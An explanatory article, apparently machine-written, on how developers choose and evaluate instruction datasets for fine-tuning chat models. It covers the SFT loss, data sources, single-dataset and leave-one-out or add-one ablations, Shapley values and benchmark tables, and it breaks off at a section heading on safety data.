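# Choosing instruction datasets for a chat model: ablation experiments, judge models and their errors

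## Instruction datasets, fine-tuning and what it means for a dataset to help

A chat model is a language model that answers requests in conversation. Developers usually build one by taking a model that has already learned to continue text and training it further on instruction datasets, which are collections of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Many such datasets are public, and most developers combine several. Some datasets improve the model, some improve one ability but weaken another, and a few make the model worse at almost everything. To measure a dataset's effect, developers train models with and without it and compare the results, using both tests with right and wrong answers and the verdicts of another language model that acts as judge.

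### From pretrained model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The larger model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, was pretrained on about 6.2 trillion tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing text, so when given a question from a school worksheet, it may well produce the next question instead of an answer.

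Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains that model further on prompts paired with answers. For example, a prompt might be "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" and its answer "The trays hold 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18 are left." Software joins the prompt and answer into one sequence, with special markers to show where the user's part ends and the model's begins. The model then learns to predict the answer, token by token.

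Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve public instruction datasets, used a loss that counts answer tokens only:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j\,:\,t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ in the sequence, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, $Y$ is the set of answer tokens, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $t_j$ based on the tokens before it. An answer token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Prompt tokens add nothing, although the model still uses them as context.

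Developers call this omission masking. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, masks everything except the model's own turns, which leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens to count toward the loss. Without masking, a model also learns to write the user's half of the conversation. On most tests, masking changes scores by only a few points, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

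The formula measures how closely the model imitates the answers, not whether they are true or useful. The model therefore picks up their length, tone and subject matter along with whatever they get right. For example, after SFT on WebInstruct, a science-heavy dataset that had looked excellent before training, an early small model from Hugging Face replied to "How are you?" with equations.

Because the loss is summed over tokens, a dataset with long answers also has more weight than its share of the examples. In the data that Chang and colleagues used, mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens that counted toward the loss.

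### Where instruction data comes from

A source here is one instruction dataset or one named group of them. Some sources began as academic tasks. FLAN v2, for example, is a large collection of classical language-processing problems for which people wrote instructions. Its answers tend to be short, often a label or a phrase.

In other datasets, people wrote both the instructions and the responses. Dolly has about 15,000 such examples, and volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. Human-written examples are expensive, so these datasets are small.

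Logged chats come from people using an existing chatbot, so the prompts are real requests and a model wrote the answers. ShareGPT and WildChat are the best-known examples. Answers in the version of ShareGPT that Wang and colleagues used were on average more than eleven times as long as those in FLAN v2. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and used WildChat instead.

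A developer can also have a generator model write the answers, and often the prompts too. Alpaca, an early dataset of this kind, contains 52,002 examples from an OpenAI model. Without further guidance, generators produce repetitive output, so Lambert and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write mathematics problems from the point of view of about 250,000 personas and then to solve them.

Some datasets target a single skill. Mathematics and code sets consist of problems with worked solutions or programs, and safety sets contain requests that the model should decline, along with disguised versions of them. People wrote some of these sets, and generator models wrote others.

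Two teams can use the same dataset name for different data. Lambert and colleagues used the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat. The *Olmo 3* team kept prompts from WildChat but had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers with long chains of reasoning. Both teams list the source as WildChat, but a result from one may not hold for the other.

### Mixtures and the tests that score them

A mixture is the combined set of sources on which a developer fine-tunes a model, together with the amount taken from each. The amounts can differ a great deal from what is on offer. Lambert and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from the roughly 22 million in OpenMathInstruct 2, and repeated a set of 24 hand-written prompts ten times over. Their full SFT mixture had 939,344 prompts:

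| Category | Main sources | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Persona MATH, NuminaMath-TIR, OpenMathInstruct 2 | 334,252 | 36% |
| Code | Evol CodeAlpaca, Persona Python | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT | 104,982 | 11% |
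| Languages other than English | Aya | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instruction following | Persona IF | 29,980 | 3% |

Developers combine instruction datasets because each one tends to improve a model on the kinds of tasks it contains but can make the model worse at others. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, most single datasets lowered the model's scores on mathematics and on questions in other languages. The team guessed that the model had partly forgotten abilities the new data never exercised. Their broadest mixture had the best average score, although it came first on only two of six tests.

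Those tests are either checkable or judge-scored benchmarks. A checkable benchmark has answers that a rule can mark, for example by checking that the final number matches or that the program passes its tests. GSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which tests short Python programs, are both checkable. In a judge-scored benchmark, such as MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, a language model grades an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use these benchmarks for open-ended requests that have no single correct answer.

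### What a claim of help has to fix

CoT is a dataset of academic problems with human-written step-by-step solutions. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it, accuracy on GSM rose from 14.5% to 40.0%. On AlpacaEval, however, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to a reference model's only 6.0% of the time. The same base model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant scored 15.0% on GSM and 58.1% on AlpacaEval. Replacing OpenAssistant with CoT would therefore gain 25 points in mathematics and lose 52 in chat, so whether CoT helps depends on the test.

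A claim that a dataset helps should also specify the point of comparison, the training budget and the base model. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for choosing training data, includes these in its definition of quality. An example is high-quality for a particular training run if using part of the training budget on it improves the chosen objective from the model's current state. By this definition, text has no quality independent of a training run. The definition is demanding, but numerical results support it.

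Whether a dataset helps depends on what the result is compared with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the LLaMA model scored 42.3 before any fine-tuning. Training on ShareGPT alone raised this to 49.3, GPT4-Alpaca alone to 46.9 and Code-Alpaca alone to 42.5. All three sources therefore help compared with the base model, though Code-Alpaca does so by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues also trained on a mixture of four human-authored datasets, which scored 50.2, and adding the same three sources to it brought the score to 49.3. The 0.9-point drop may be chance, but the seven-point gain from ShareGPT is gone, presumably because the mixture already supplied whatever ShareGPT had added to the base model. A developer deciding what to put in a mixture cares about the comparison with the mixture, which takes more compute to run.

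The budget is easier to overlook. A developer who adds a source can either train on the whole larger mixture, which gives the new model more training as well as different data, or hold the total constant by shrinking other sources. Both experiments are reasonable, but they test different things. *Olmo 3*, for instance, added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base of 100,000, so the enlarged runs used up to twice as many examples as the run they were compared with.

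The number of passes over the data (epochs) also matters, but its effect varies. Hugging Face nearly doubled one coding score by training for five epochs instead of one on the same mixture. When Chang and colleagues trained on nine million examples, scores on held-out tests flattened within the first epoch, even as the loss kept falling. A source, particularly a small one, may look useless in a short run only because the model hasn't trained on it for long enough.

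A dataset's effect depends on the base model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of several sizes on the same mixture. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 points and lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's by 3.7. On MMLU, the two models gained 13.3 and 0.5 points. The larger model could already do much of what the data taught, and had more ability to lose. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save compute by testing datasets on a small model and applying the results to a large one. Hugging Face almost never changes the base model for such experiments, on the grounds that behavior depends too much on it.

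A usable claim that a dataset helps must therefore specify the data added, the mixture it was added to, what was held constant, the base model, and the measured effect. For example, adding 50,000 worked solutions to a particular mixture, with the total number of training tokens held constant, might raise a particular base model's GSM accuracy by three points. Much of the published evidence omits at least one of these details.

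### SFT as an intermediate stage

SFT is now seldom the last training step. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual order as SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning (RL). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. In RL, the model produces its own answers, and a program or a judge model rewards the good ones.

Pipelines vary from this order. *ZGCM-1* (2026) goes from SFT straight to RL, and Chang and colleagues follow SFT with seven further stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a different order altogether, starting with training on a teacher model's output, then DPO, then short rounds of SFT alternating with RL.

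Training stages after SFT can change scores more than most dataset choices do. The 8-billion-parameter model from Lambert and colleagues scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT and 34.5 after the final stage. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 43.7, while its safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested hundreds of models and found that later training often doesn't improve them equally, so the best model after SFT may not be the best after RL. In one set of runs, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training only on short examples tended to give a better SFT score but a worse final model than training on examples of mixed length. With one base model, Qwen3, more SFT data raised the SFT score substantially but did not change the final result.

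These experiments covered mathematical reasoning in models of up to 12 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about chat. Kang and colleagues did find two better predictors than the SFT score: the loss on held-out reasoning examples, and the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. Both are worth measuring before the expensive stages begin if a developer is choosing between two mixtures with similar SFT scores.

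## Training on one dataset at a time

The simplest way to compare sources is to fine-tune a fresh copy of one base model on each of them and run every copy through the same benchmarks. The effect of a source is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's. This design takes little compute and effort, because each run trains on a single dataset and researchers don't have to choose a mixture first. In the best-known example, from 2023, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of twelve public datasets.

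### Twelve datasets on one base model

Every run used the same chat format, the same learning rate and two passes over the data. The team cut CoT and FLAN v2 to 100,000 examples each. The other datasets ranged from 15,011 examples (Dolly) to 210,311 (Baize, in which ChatGPT converses with itself).

Five of the six benchmarks were checkable: MMLU, GSM, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), HumanEval and TyDiQA. In TyDiQA, the model answers questions in eleven languages from a passage that contains the answer. The sixth was AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows seven of the twelve datasets and the team's broadest mixture, Human+GPT, which combines seven sources. The last column averages the five checkable scores.

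| Training data | GSM | BBH | MMLU | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Average of six | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 39.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – | 33.6 |
| SuperNI | 4.0 | 4.5 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| CoT | 40.0 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 50.6 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
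| Self-Instruct | 11.0 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 38.8 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 40.5 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 42.9 |

No dataset was best on every benchmark. Training on SuperNI, a collection of academic language tasks with human-written instructions, lowered the GSM score from 14.5 to 4.0 but gave the highest TyDiQA score. ShareGPT had the highest average of any single dataset, 42.0, but lowered TyDiQA from 43.2 to 30.5. The mixture of datasets averaged 45.2 and scored highest on only two benchmarks, GSM and BBH.

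ShareGPT ranks first only because of AlpacaEval. Scores on that test range from 3.2 to 70.5, so it affects the average far more than MMLU does, and they also correlate strongly with the number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Without AlpacaEval, CoT averages 39.5 and ShareGPT 36.3, and GPT4-Alpaca drops from second place to seventh. On the five tests with checkable answers, only CoT, ShareGPT, FLAN v2 and Dolly raise the model's average above its level before fine-tuning. The other eight can still be useful, since the base model could barely follow instructions, but most of them somewhat reduced its measured ability.

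Small differences in the GSM column mean little because the team used only 200 of the test's 1,319 questions to save time, so each question is worth half a point. Training on SuperNI reduced the number of correct answers by 21, while training on Code-Alpaca reduced it by two, for a score of 13.5.

### Forgotten skills or a changed format

Six of the twelve datasets lowered the model's GSM score, and eight lowered its TyDiQA score. Wang and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, since most of the datasets contain little step-by-step reasoning and little text in languages other than English. Self-Instruct lowered all five checkable scores, which they attributed to the poor quality of its text, generated by the original GPT-3. They ran no experiment to test either explanation.

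The results only partly fit the forgetting hypothesis. OpenAssistant contains conversations in many languages, yet training on it lowered TyDiQA by almost ten points. Answer length may be a better explanation. TyDiQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, so a correct answer with two polite sentences added loses points. Training on each of the three datasets with the longest answers (ShareGPT, OpenAssistant and GPT4-Alpaca) lowered the score by at least 9.8 points.

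The smaller LLaMA model gives clearer evidence that format matters. After training on SuperNI, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 on BBH when the examples in the prompt included step-by-step reasoning, but 37.4 when they gave only the answer. The base model had scored 33.0 and 32.2. The trained model could evidently still do the tasks, but not with the step-by-step format used for the main results. At 13 billion parameters, however, the SuperNI model did badly with both kinds of prompt (4.5 and 9.4), so format may not explain all of the decline.

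Later research has shown that an apparently lost skill can remain in the model. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task almost perfectly, then fell to about 10% accuracy on it within 150 steps of training on another. Brief retraining on half of the original examples restored its performance on the other half. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. This distinction matters when choosing data because a small amount in the right format may restore a hidden skill.

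The 2023 study's best evidence on weak generators is its comparison of Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca. The two datasets have the same prompts, but an older OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Training on GPT-4's answers gave scores 7 points higher on GSM and 6.7 points higher on HumanEval, but 7.6 points lower on TyDiQA. These differences are consistent with the generator having an effect, but GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the generator.

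### A thousand runs with datasets of equal size

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) repeated the design on a much larger scale. They trained twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten English datasets. Of the 1,070 training runs they launched, 1,059 finished. The main results include only ten of the twelve base models because of problems during evaluation.

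The main comparison used 1,000 random examples from each dataset, with the same prompt template, learning rate, batch size and number of passes (ten) for every base model. These settings came from trials on Llama 3 8B, so they may not have been the best ones for other models.

Alpaca generally raised scores, as did UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The two mathematics datasets mainly helped on mathematics, while Magicoder, a code dataset, helped on code and a wider range of other tests. FLAN lowered most scores. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully selected examples, did no better than random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat.

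Alpaca does much better here than in the 2023 study, where it lowered scores on GSM, BBH and TyDiQA. The base models are newer and the sample is a fiftieth of the size, but the testing also differs. Harada and colleagues mostly tested without worked examples in the prompt, so nothing showed the base model what kind of answer was needed. A dataset can then probably raise many scores just by teaching the model to answer the question.

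The best predictor of a dataset's effect was its perplexity under the base model before fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains across many of the models and benchmarks. Average length was only modestly related to the gains. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark was almost unrelated to them (the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant).

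This result is useful because a developer can calculate perplexity without training anything. But the team tested only ten datasets, which differ in many other ways, and never varied perplexity on its own. The mathematics datasets improved mathematics performance the most, so the weak correlation with similarity does not mean that subject matter is irrelevant.

### Whether a ranking holds for another base model

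Developers want to know whether a dataset that did well on someone else's model will do well on theirs. Harada and colleagues found broad similarities across models. About five underlying patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation in all the models' results, and models from the same family responded much alike. But two datasets that changed benchmark scores in similar ways on one model could change them in unrelated or even opposite ways on another.

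A rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two models put the datasets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In *OpenDataArena* (2025), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets, one at a time, and compared the rankings of 23 of them on Qwen2.5 7B and its successor Qwen3 8B:

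| Benchmarks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |
| Overall | 0.44 |

The best dataset for mathematics on Qwen2.5 was also the best on Qwen3, but the best dataset for general tests on Qwen2.5 came twentieth on Qwen3. According to the team, Qwen3 had already learned what the general datasets teach, so training on them adds little or even does harm.

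Different training settings may also be responsible. The published settings for Qwen2.5 include one configuration for ordinary datasets and another for long reasoning, but those for Qwen3 include only the long-reasoning one. If the team used that configuration for every Qwen3 run, they trained Qwen3 on ordinary datasets at ten times the learning rate they used for Qwen2.5. Several datasets with ordinary-length answers did fall sharply in the general ranking.

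Rankings appear to hold better between sizes of the same model. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, though it compares selections from one pool of data rather than separate datasets. The averages that Wang and colleagues published for LLaMA 7B and 13B imply a correlation of about 0.88 across their twelve datasets.

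A dataset's effect on one size of model may not hold for another. Training on ShareGPT raised the GSM score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA by 12.5 points but lowered that of the 7-billion one by half a point. Its effect on TyDiQA was more consistent, lowering scores by 12 to 25 points on all four sizes of the model. Tests on a small model from the same family can therefore help a developer discard the worst datasets, but they poorly predict how much the good ones will improve a larger model.

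### Dataset size and answer length

In the 2023 study, each model was trained for two passes over its dataset, whatever the dataset's size, so Baize provided fourteen times as many training examples as Dolly. Datasets can differ even more in the amount of answer text. ShareGPT had at least nineteen times as much as FLAN v2. A higher score for ShareGPT could mean that its answers are better, more numerous, or longer.

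Cutting every dataset to the same number of examples solves only part of this problem, and it tests a small sample of each dataset instead of the whole. When Harada and colleagues increased the sample from 1,000 to 20,000 examples on three base models, they found no consistent gain in accuracy. *OpenDataArena* reports that very small datasets usually did worse than the best large ones. Training on LIMO, which has 817 mathematics problems, even lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.1 8B. But *OpenDataArena* compared whole datasets that differ in content as well as size, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of size.

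Datasets with equal numbers of examples can still differ in answer length. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on 10,000 examples from each of nine datasets. Training on Magicoder, a programming dataset, raised accuracy on GSM from 9.8% to 19.2%. Training on Goat, an arithmetic dataset, raised it only to 13.4%. The team attributes the difference to answer length, because Goat's answers are short while Magicoder's are closer in length to worked solutions of word problems. They found that fine-tuned models often carry the answer length of their training data over to other tasks.

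Whether longer answers help depends on the task. In *OpenDataArena*, average answer length correlated at 0.81 with mathematics scores and −0.29 with code scores. The mathematics figure probably overstates the effect of length alone, because many of the datasets with the longest answers are also recent and written by strong reasoning models. *OpenDataArena* also used a higher learning rate for long reasoning data when training Qwen2.5.

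In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) controlled for more of these differences. They took 31,600 questions from each source, had DeepSeek R1 write all the answers, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set. Among the sources of programming questions, the average score on code tests still ranged widely, from 27.5 for the best to 7.0 for the weakest listed. The generator and the number of examples were the same for every source, so the questions themselves must matter. The sets still differed in answer length, because some questions draw longer answers than others, and in repetition, because the team repeated questions from sources that had too few.

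### From single datasets to a mixture

Training on a single dataset shows its effect in isolation, which can differ from its effect in a mixture. When Wang and colleagues trained on ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca separately, each lowered the TyDiQA score by between 4 and 20 points. The Human+GPT mixture, which contains all three, scored 45.6, above the base model's 43.2. The other sources in the mixture largely removed the problem ShareGPT caused alone, so its single-dataset TyDiQA result would have been a poor reason to reject it.

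Gains can shrink in the same way. OpenAssistant alone reached 58.1 on AlpacaEval, but the mixture that combined it with CoT, FLAN v2 and Dolly reached only 35.0, presumably because the model also learned the style of the short answers in the other datasets. The same mixture kept almost all of CoT's gain in mathematics, scoring 38.5 on GSM compared with 40.0 for CoT alone. No one could have predicted from the single-dataset scores which gain would remain in the mixture.

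Such scores are a better guide when the sources are similar and serve one purpose. Guha and colleagues ranked their question sources one at a time and found that using questions from the best one or two gave better reasoning models than using the best eight or sixteen. A chat mixture has to serve many purposes, and training on some of its sources alone makes little sense. A model trained only on requests that it should decline would probably learn to decline almost everything, and the 24 hand-written prompts in Lambert and colleagues' mixture could hardly turn a base model into a chatbot. Testing whether such a source is worth including requires training on the mixture with and without it.

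## Removing one source from a mixture, or adding one to it

Developers measure a source's effect within a mixture in two main ways. Leave-one-out starts with the full mixture, removes one source and retrains. Add-one starts with a smaller base mixture, adds one source and retrains. Let $S(D)$ be a model's benchmark score after training on the data $D$, let $N$ be the full mixture and let $B$ be the base mixture. For a source $k$, the two effects are

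$$\mathrm{LOO}_k = S(N) - S(N \setminus \{k\}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ADD}_k = S(B \cup \{k\}) - S(B)$$

In both cases, a positive number means the source raised the score. The two numbers can differ widely for the same source, because its effect depends on what else the model trains on.

### Sources that overlap

Suppose a mixture contains two mathematics datasets that teach nearly the same things. On a mathematics test, the model scores 40 with neither dataset, 60 with either one and 61 with both. Leave-one-out gives each dataset an effect of 61 − 60 = 1 point, so both look dispensable, but removing both lowers the score by 21 points. Add-one, starting with neither dataset, gives each an effect of 60 − 40 = 20 points. A developer who added the two effects would expect a score of 80 with both datasets, but the actual score is 61.

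Two sources can also raise the score only when used together. Suppose the score is 40 with neither source or just one of them, and 50 with both. Leave-one-out then credits each source with 10 points and add-one credits each with 0, so a developer who relied on add-one would reject both and miss the 10-point gain.

A small leave-one-out effect is therefore a good reason to remove a source, but not to remove two such sources at once. After each removal, the developer has to measure the remaining sources again.

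The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide the total gain among the sources. Imagine adding the sources one at a time, in some order, and crediting each with the change in score when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[S(T \cup \{k\}) - S(T)\bigr]$$

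Here $n$ is the number of sources and $T$ runs over every set of sources other than $k$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $T$ come before $k$. In the mathematics example, each dataset comes first in one of the two orders, where it adds 20 points, and second in the other, where it adds 1. Each therefore has a Shapley value of (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5, and the two values add up to the whole gain of 21 points.

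That makes Shapley values suitable for sharing credit, for example among several companies that each supply a dataset. They are less useful for deciding what to remove. Each mathematics dataset has a value of 10.5, but the developer would lose only one point by dropping either one.

### The cost of measuring every combination

Lambert and colleagues trained their final 8-billion-parameter SFT model on 32 H100 GPUs for six hours, or 192 H100-hours. With 15 sources, leave-one-out takes 16 runs of at most that length, or up to about 3,000 H100-hours. At the $2 an hour that the *Olmo 3* team assumes in its cost estimate, that costs up to about $6,000. Computing exact Shapley values takes many more runs because it requires a score for every subset of the sources.

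Fifteen sources have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. Training a model on each subset would take 6.3 million H100-hours if every run took as long as one on the full mixture, or about half that if training time were proportional to subset size. Each additional source doubles the number of runs.

The problem is far worse for single examples, where most of this research began. *SHED* (2024) defines a Shapley value for each example in a fine-tuning set and notes that calculating it directly is impractical because the computation grows exponentially. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to whole sources, which are few enough to make direct calculation at least worth considering.

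Sampling reduces the computation needed. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) draws random subsets of the data, removes examples from each in a random order, and averages the changes in score. It also fits a small classifier to the large model's internal representations instead of retraining the large model. A developer could similarly sample random orders in which to remove whole sources. Ten random orders of 15 sources would need about 140 runs, since every order shares the full mixture and the base model without fine-tuning. The average would still contain sampling error.

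Most teams use a simpler method. Hugging Face recommends testing one change to a training setup at a time, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next against the improved version. Leave-one-out is an optional addition for teams with enough compute. Applied to datasets, this procedure tests them in only one of the possible orders, so if two datasets overlap, the first one tested will look valuable and the second nearly useless. The resulting mixture may be fine, but the recorded gains don't reliably measure each dataset's value.

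Removing similar datasets as a group takes fewer training runs than removing them one by one, and it measures the joint effect of overlapping datasets, which individual removals can miss. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from Meta, describes a leave-one-out test of seven groups of instruction data, one of which was the Tülu 3 data of Lambert and colleagues. Removing the Tülu 3 group or a group of science data from Nvidia's Nemotron hurt the model most, and the team adjusted its mixture accordingly.

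### Removing groups of sources from a full mixture

Lambert and colleagues published the most informative example of leave-one-out for a general chat mixture. After settling on their 939,344 prompts, they retrained the 8-billion-parameter model four times, each time without one group. The persona group contains the mathematics, code and instruction-following examples that they generated with personas. IFEval is a checkable test of whether answers obey precise constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. The table gives leave-one-out effects, so a positive number means that the group helped:

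| Group removed | Share of prompts | Average of 12 tests | GSM | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 11% | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +4.9 | −2.1 |
| Safety | 12% | +2.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 | +1.7 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +18.4 |
| Persona | 30% | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +19.2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Mathematics | 36% | +1.9 | +12.1 | +8.0 | +0.2 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

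All four groups raised the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, whereas changing the seed moved it by about 0.3 points. WildChat helped on ten of the twelve tests, most of all on AlpacaEval 2, while the gains from the safety and mathematics groups came mostly on the tests they target.

The gain from the persona group comes entirely from IFEval. Removing the group raised the total score across the other eleven tests by 0.8 points. Only 29,980 of the group's 284,919 prompts concern instruction following, and these probably account for nearly all of its measured benefit. Removing the group lowered MATH by 1.4 points but raised GSM from 76.2 to 76.8, although Lambert and colleagues write that the mathematics scores also fell.

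The persona mathematics data may still be useful. It supplies about 220,000 of the mixture's 334,000 mathematics prompts, and removing it left 114,000 from NuminaMath-TIR and OpenMathInstruct 2. When the team removed the mathematics data, presumably including the persona problems, GSM fell by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0. This looks like the overlap in the invented example, with either part alone able to produce most of the gain. A run with only the persona problems would confirm it.

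The average also depends on which tests it includes. Safety counts as one of twelve tests here, so the 18.4-point effect on the safety score adds 1.5 points to the average. Without that score, the safety group's effect on the average would have been about 0.6 points.

### Adding categories to a small base mixture

*Olmo 3* used add-one tests to build the mixtures for its "Instruct" models, which answer directly, and its "Think" models, which reason at length first. Each test started with 100,000 examples and added at most 100,000 more from one category. To save time, the tests used earlier OLMo 2 models.

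For the Instruct model, the base mixture was a sample of general instruction data. The table shows the published average of eight tests, and the average without AlpacaEval, which is the only one of the eight that a judge model scores:

| Training data | Average of eight | Average without AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 29.0 | 32.3 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
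| Base + WildChat | 30.9 | 32.6 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 |
| Base + instruction following | 30.7 | 34.3 | 5.5 | 14.6 | 74.1 |
| Base + FLAN | 30.3 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 60.3 |
| Base + science | 29.4 | 32.6 | 6.8 | 20.7 | 57.3 |
| Base + mathematics | 29.3 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 18.3 | 54.0 |
| Base + Aya (multilingual) | 29.1 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 21.3 | 60.3 |
| Base + code | 28.7 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 26.8 | 57.3 |
| Base + safety | 27.0 | 29.9 | 6.8 | 14.0 | 56.0 |

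WildChat has the highest average, but without AlpacaEval it drops to fourth among the enlarged mixtures, almost level with Aya and science. Its gains and losses across the eight tests add up to 15.4 points, of which 13.4 come from AlpacaEval, so its first place depends on the scores of a single judge model. That doesn't justify leaving WildChat out of a chat model's training data, because AlpacaEval is the only one of the eight tests that measures open-ended conversation.

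The rankings of other categories also depend on one or two tests. Adding instruction-following data raised IFEval by 12.4 points and, oddly, GSM by 12.1, more than the 9.6-point gain from mathematics data. It also reduced the number of HumanEval problems solved from 38 to 24 out of 164. Adding any other category lowered IFEval, possibly because it halved the share of examples that teach the model to obey constraints.

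Safety data produced the largest loss of any category, two points. None of the eight tests measures safety, so the table can show harm from the data but not its intended benefit. Most of the loss comes from HumanEval, where the number of problems solved fell from 38 to 23, and from IFEval. The changes on the other six tests nearly cancel out.

The results for the Think model were different. Its base mixture contained only long reasoning examples, and adding safety data raised the average of nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9. Almost all of that gain came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0. Adding multilingual data raised AlpacaEval to 30.2, and adding instruction-following data raised it to 34.2. A base with so little ordinary conversation probably benefits from almost any source of normal requests and replies. The same gain would be much harder to get from a base that already contained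 chat.

In two further runs, the team replaced the base mixture's code examples with a different code dataset in each. One replacement lowered the average by 4.7 points and HumanEval by 12.8. The other lowered the average by 2.3 points but raised MBPP, a second programming test, by 3.1. The team still included both datasets in the final mixture. It kept at least some of every dataset it tested because it had found that each generally helped on at least one test.

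Requiring a dataset to raise at least one of nine scores is a weak standard. If the dataset had no effect and each score moved up or down at random, the chance that at least one would rise would be 511 in 512. A stricter rule would specify before the run which score the dataset should improve and how far the others may fall.

### Whether safety data weakens other skills

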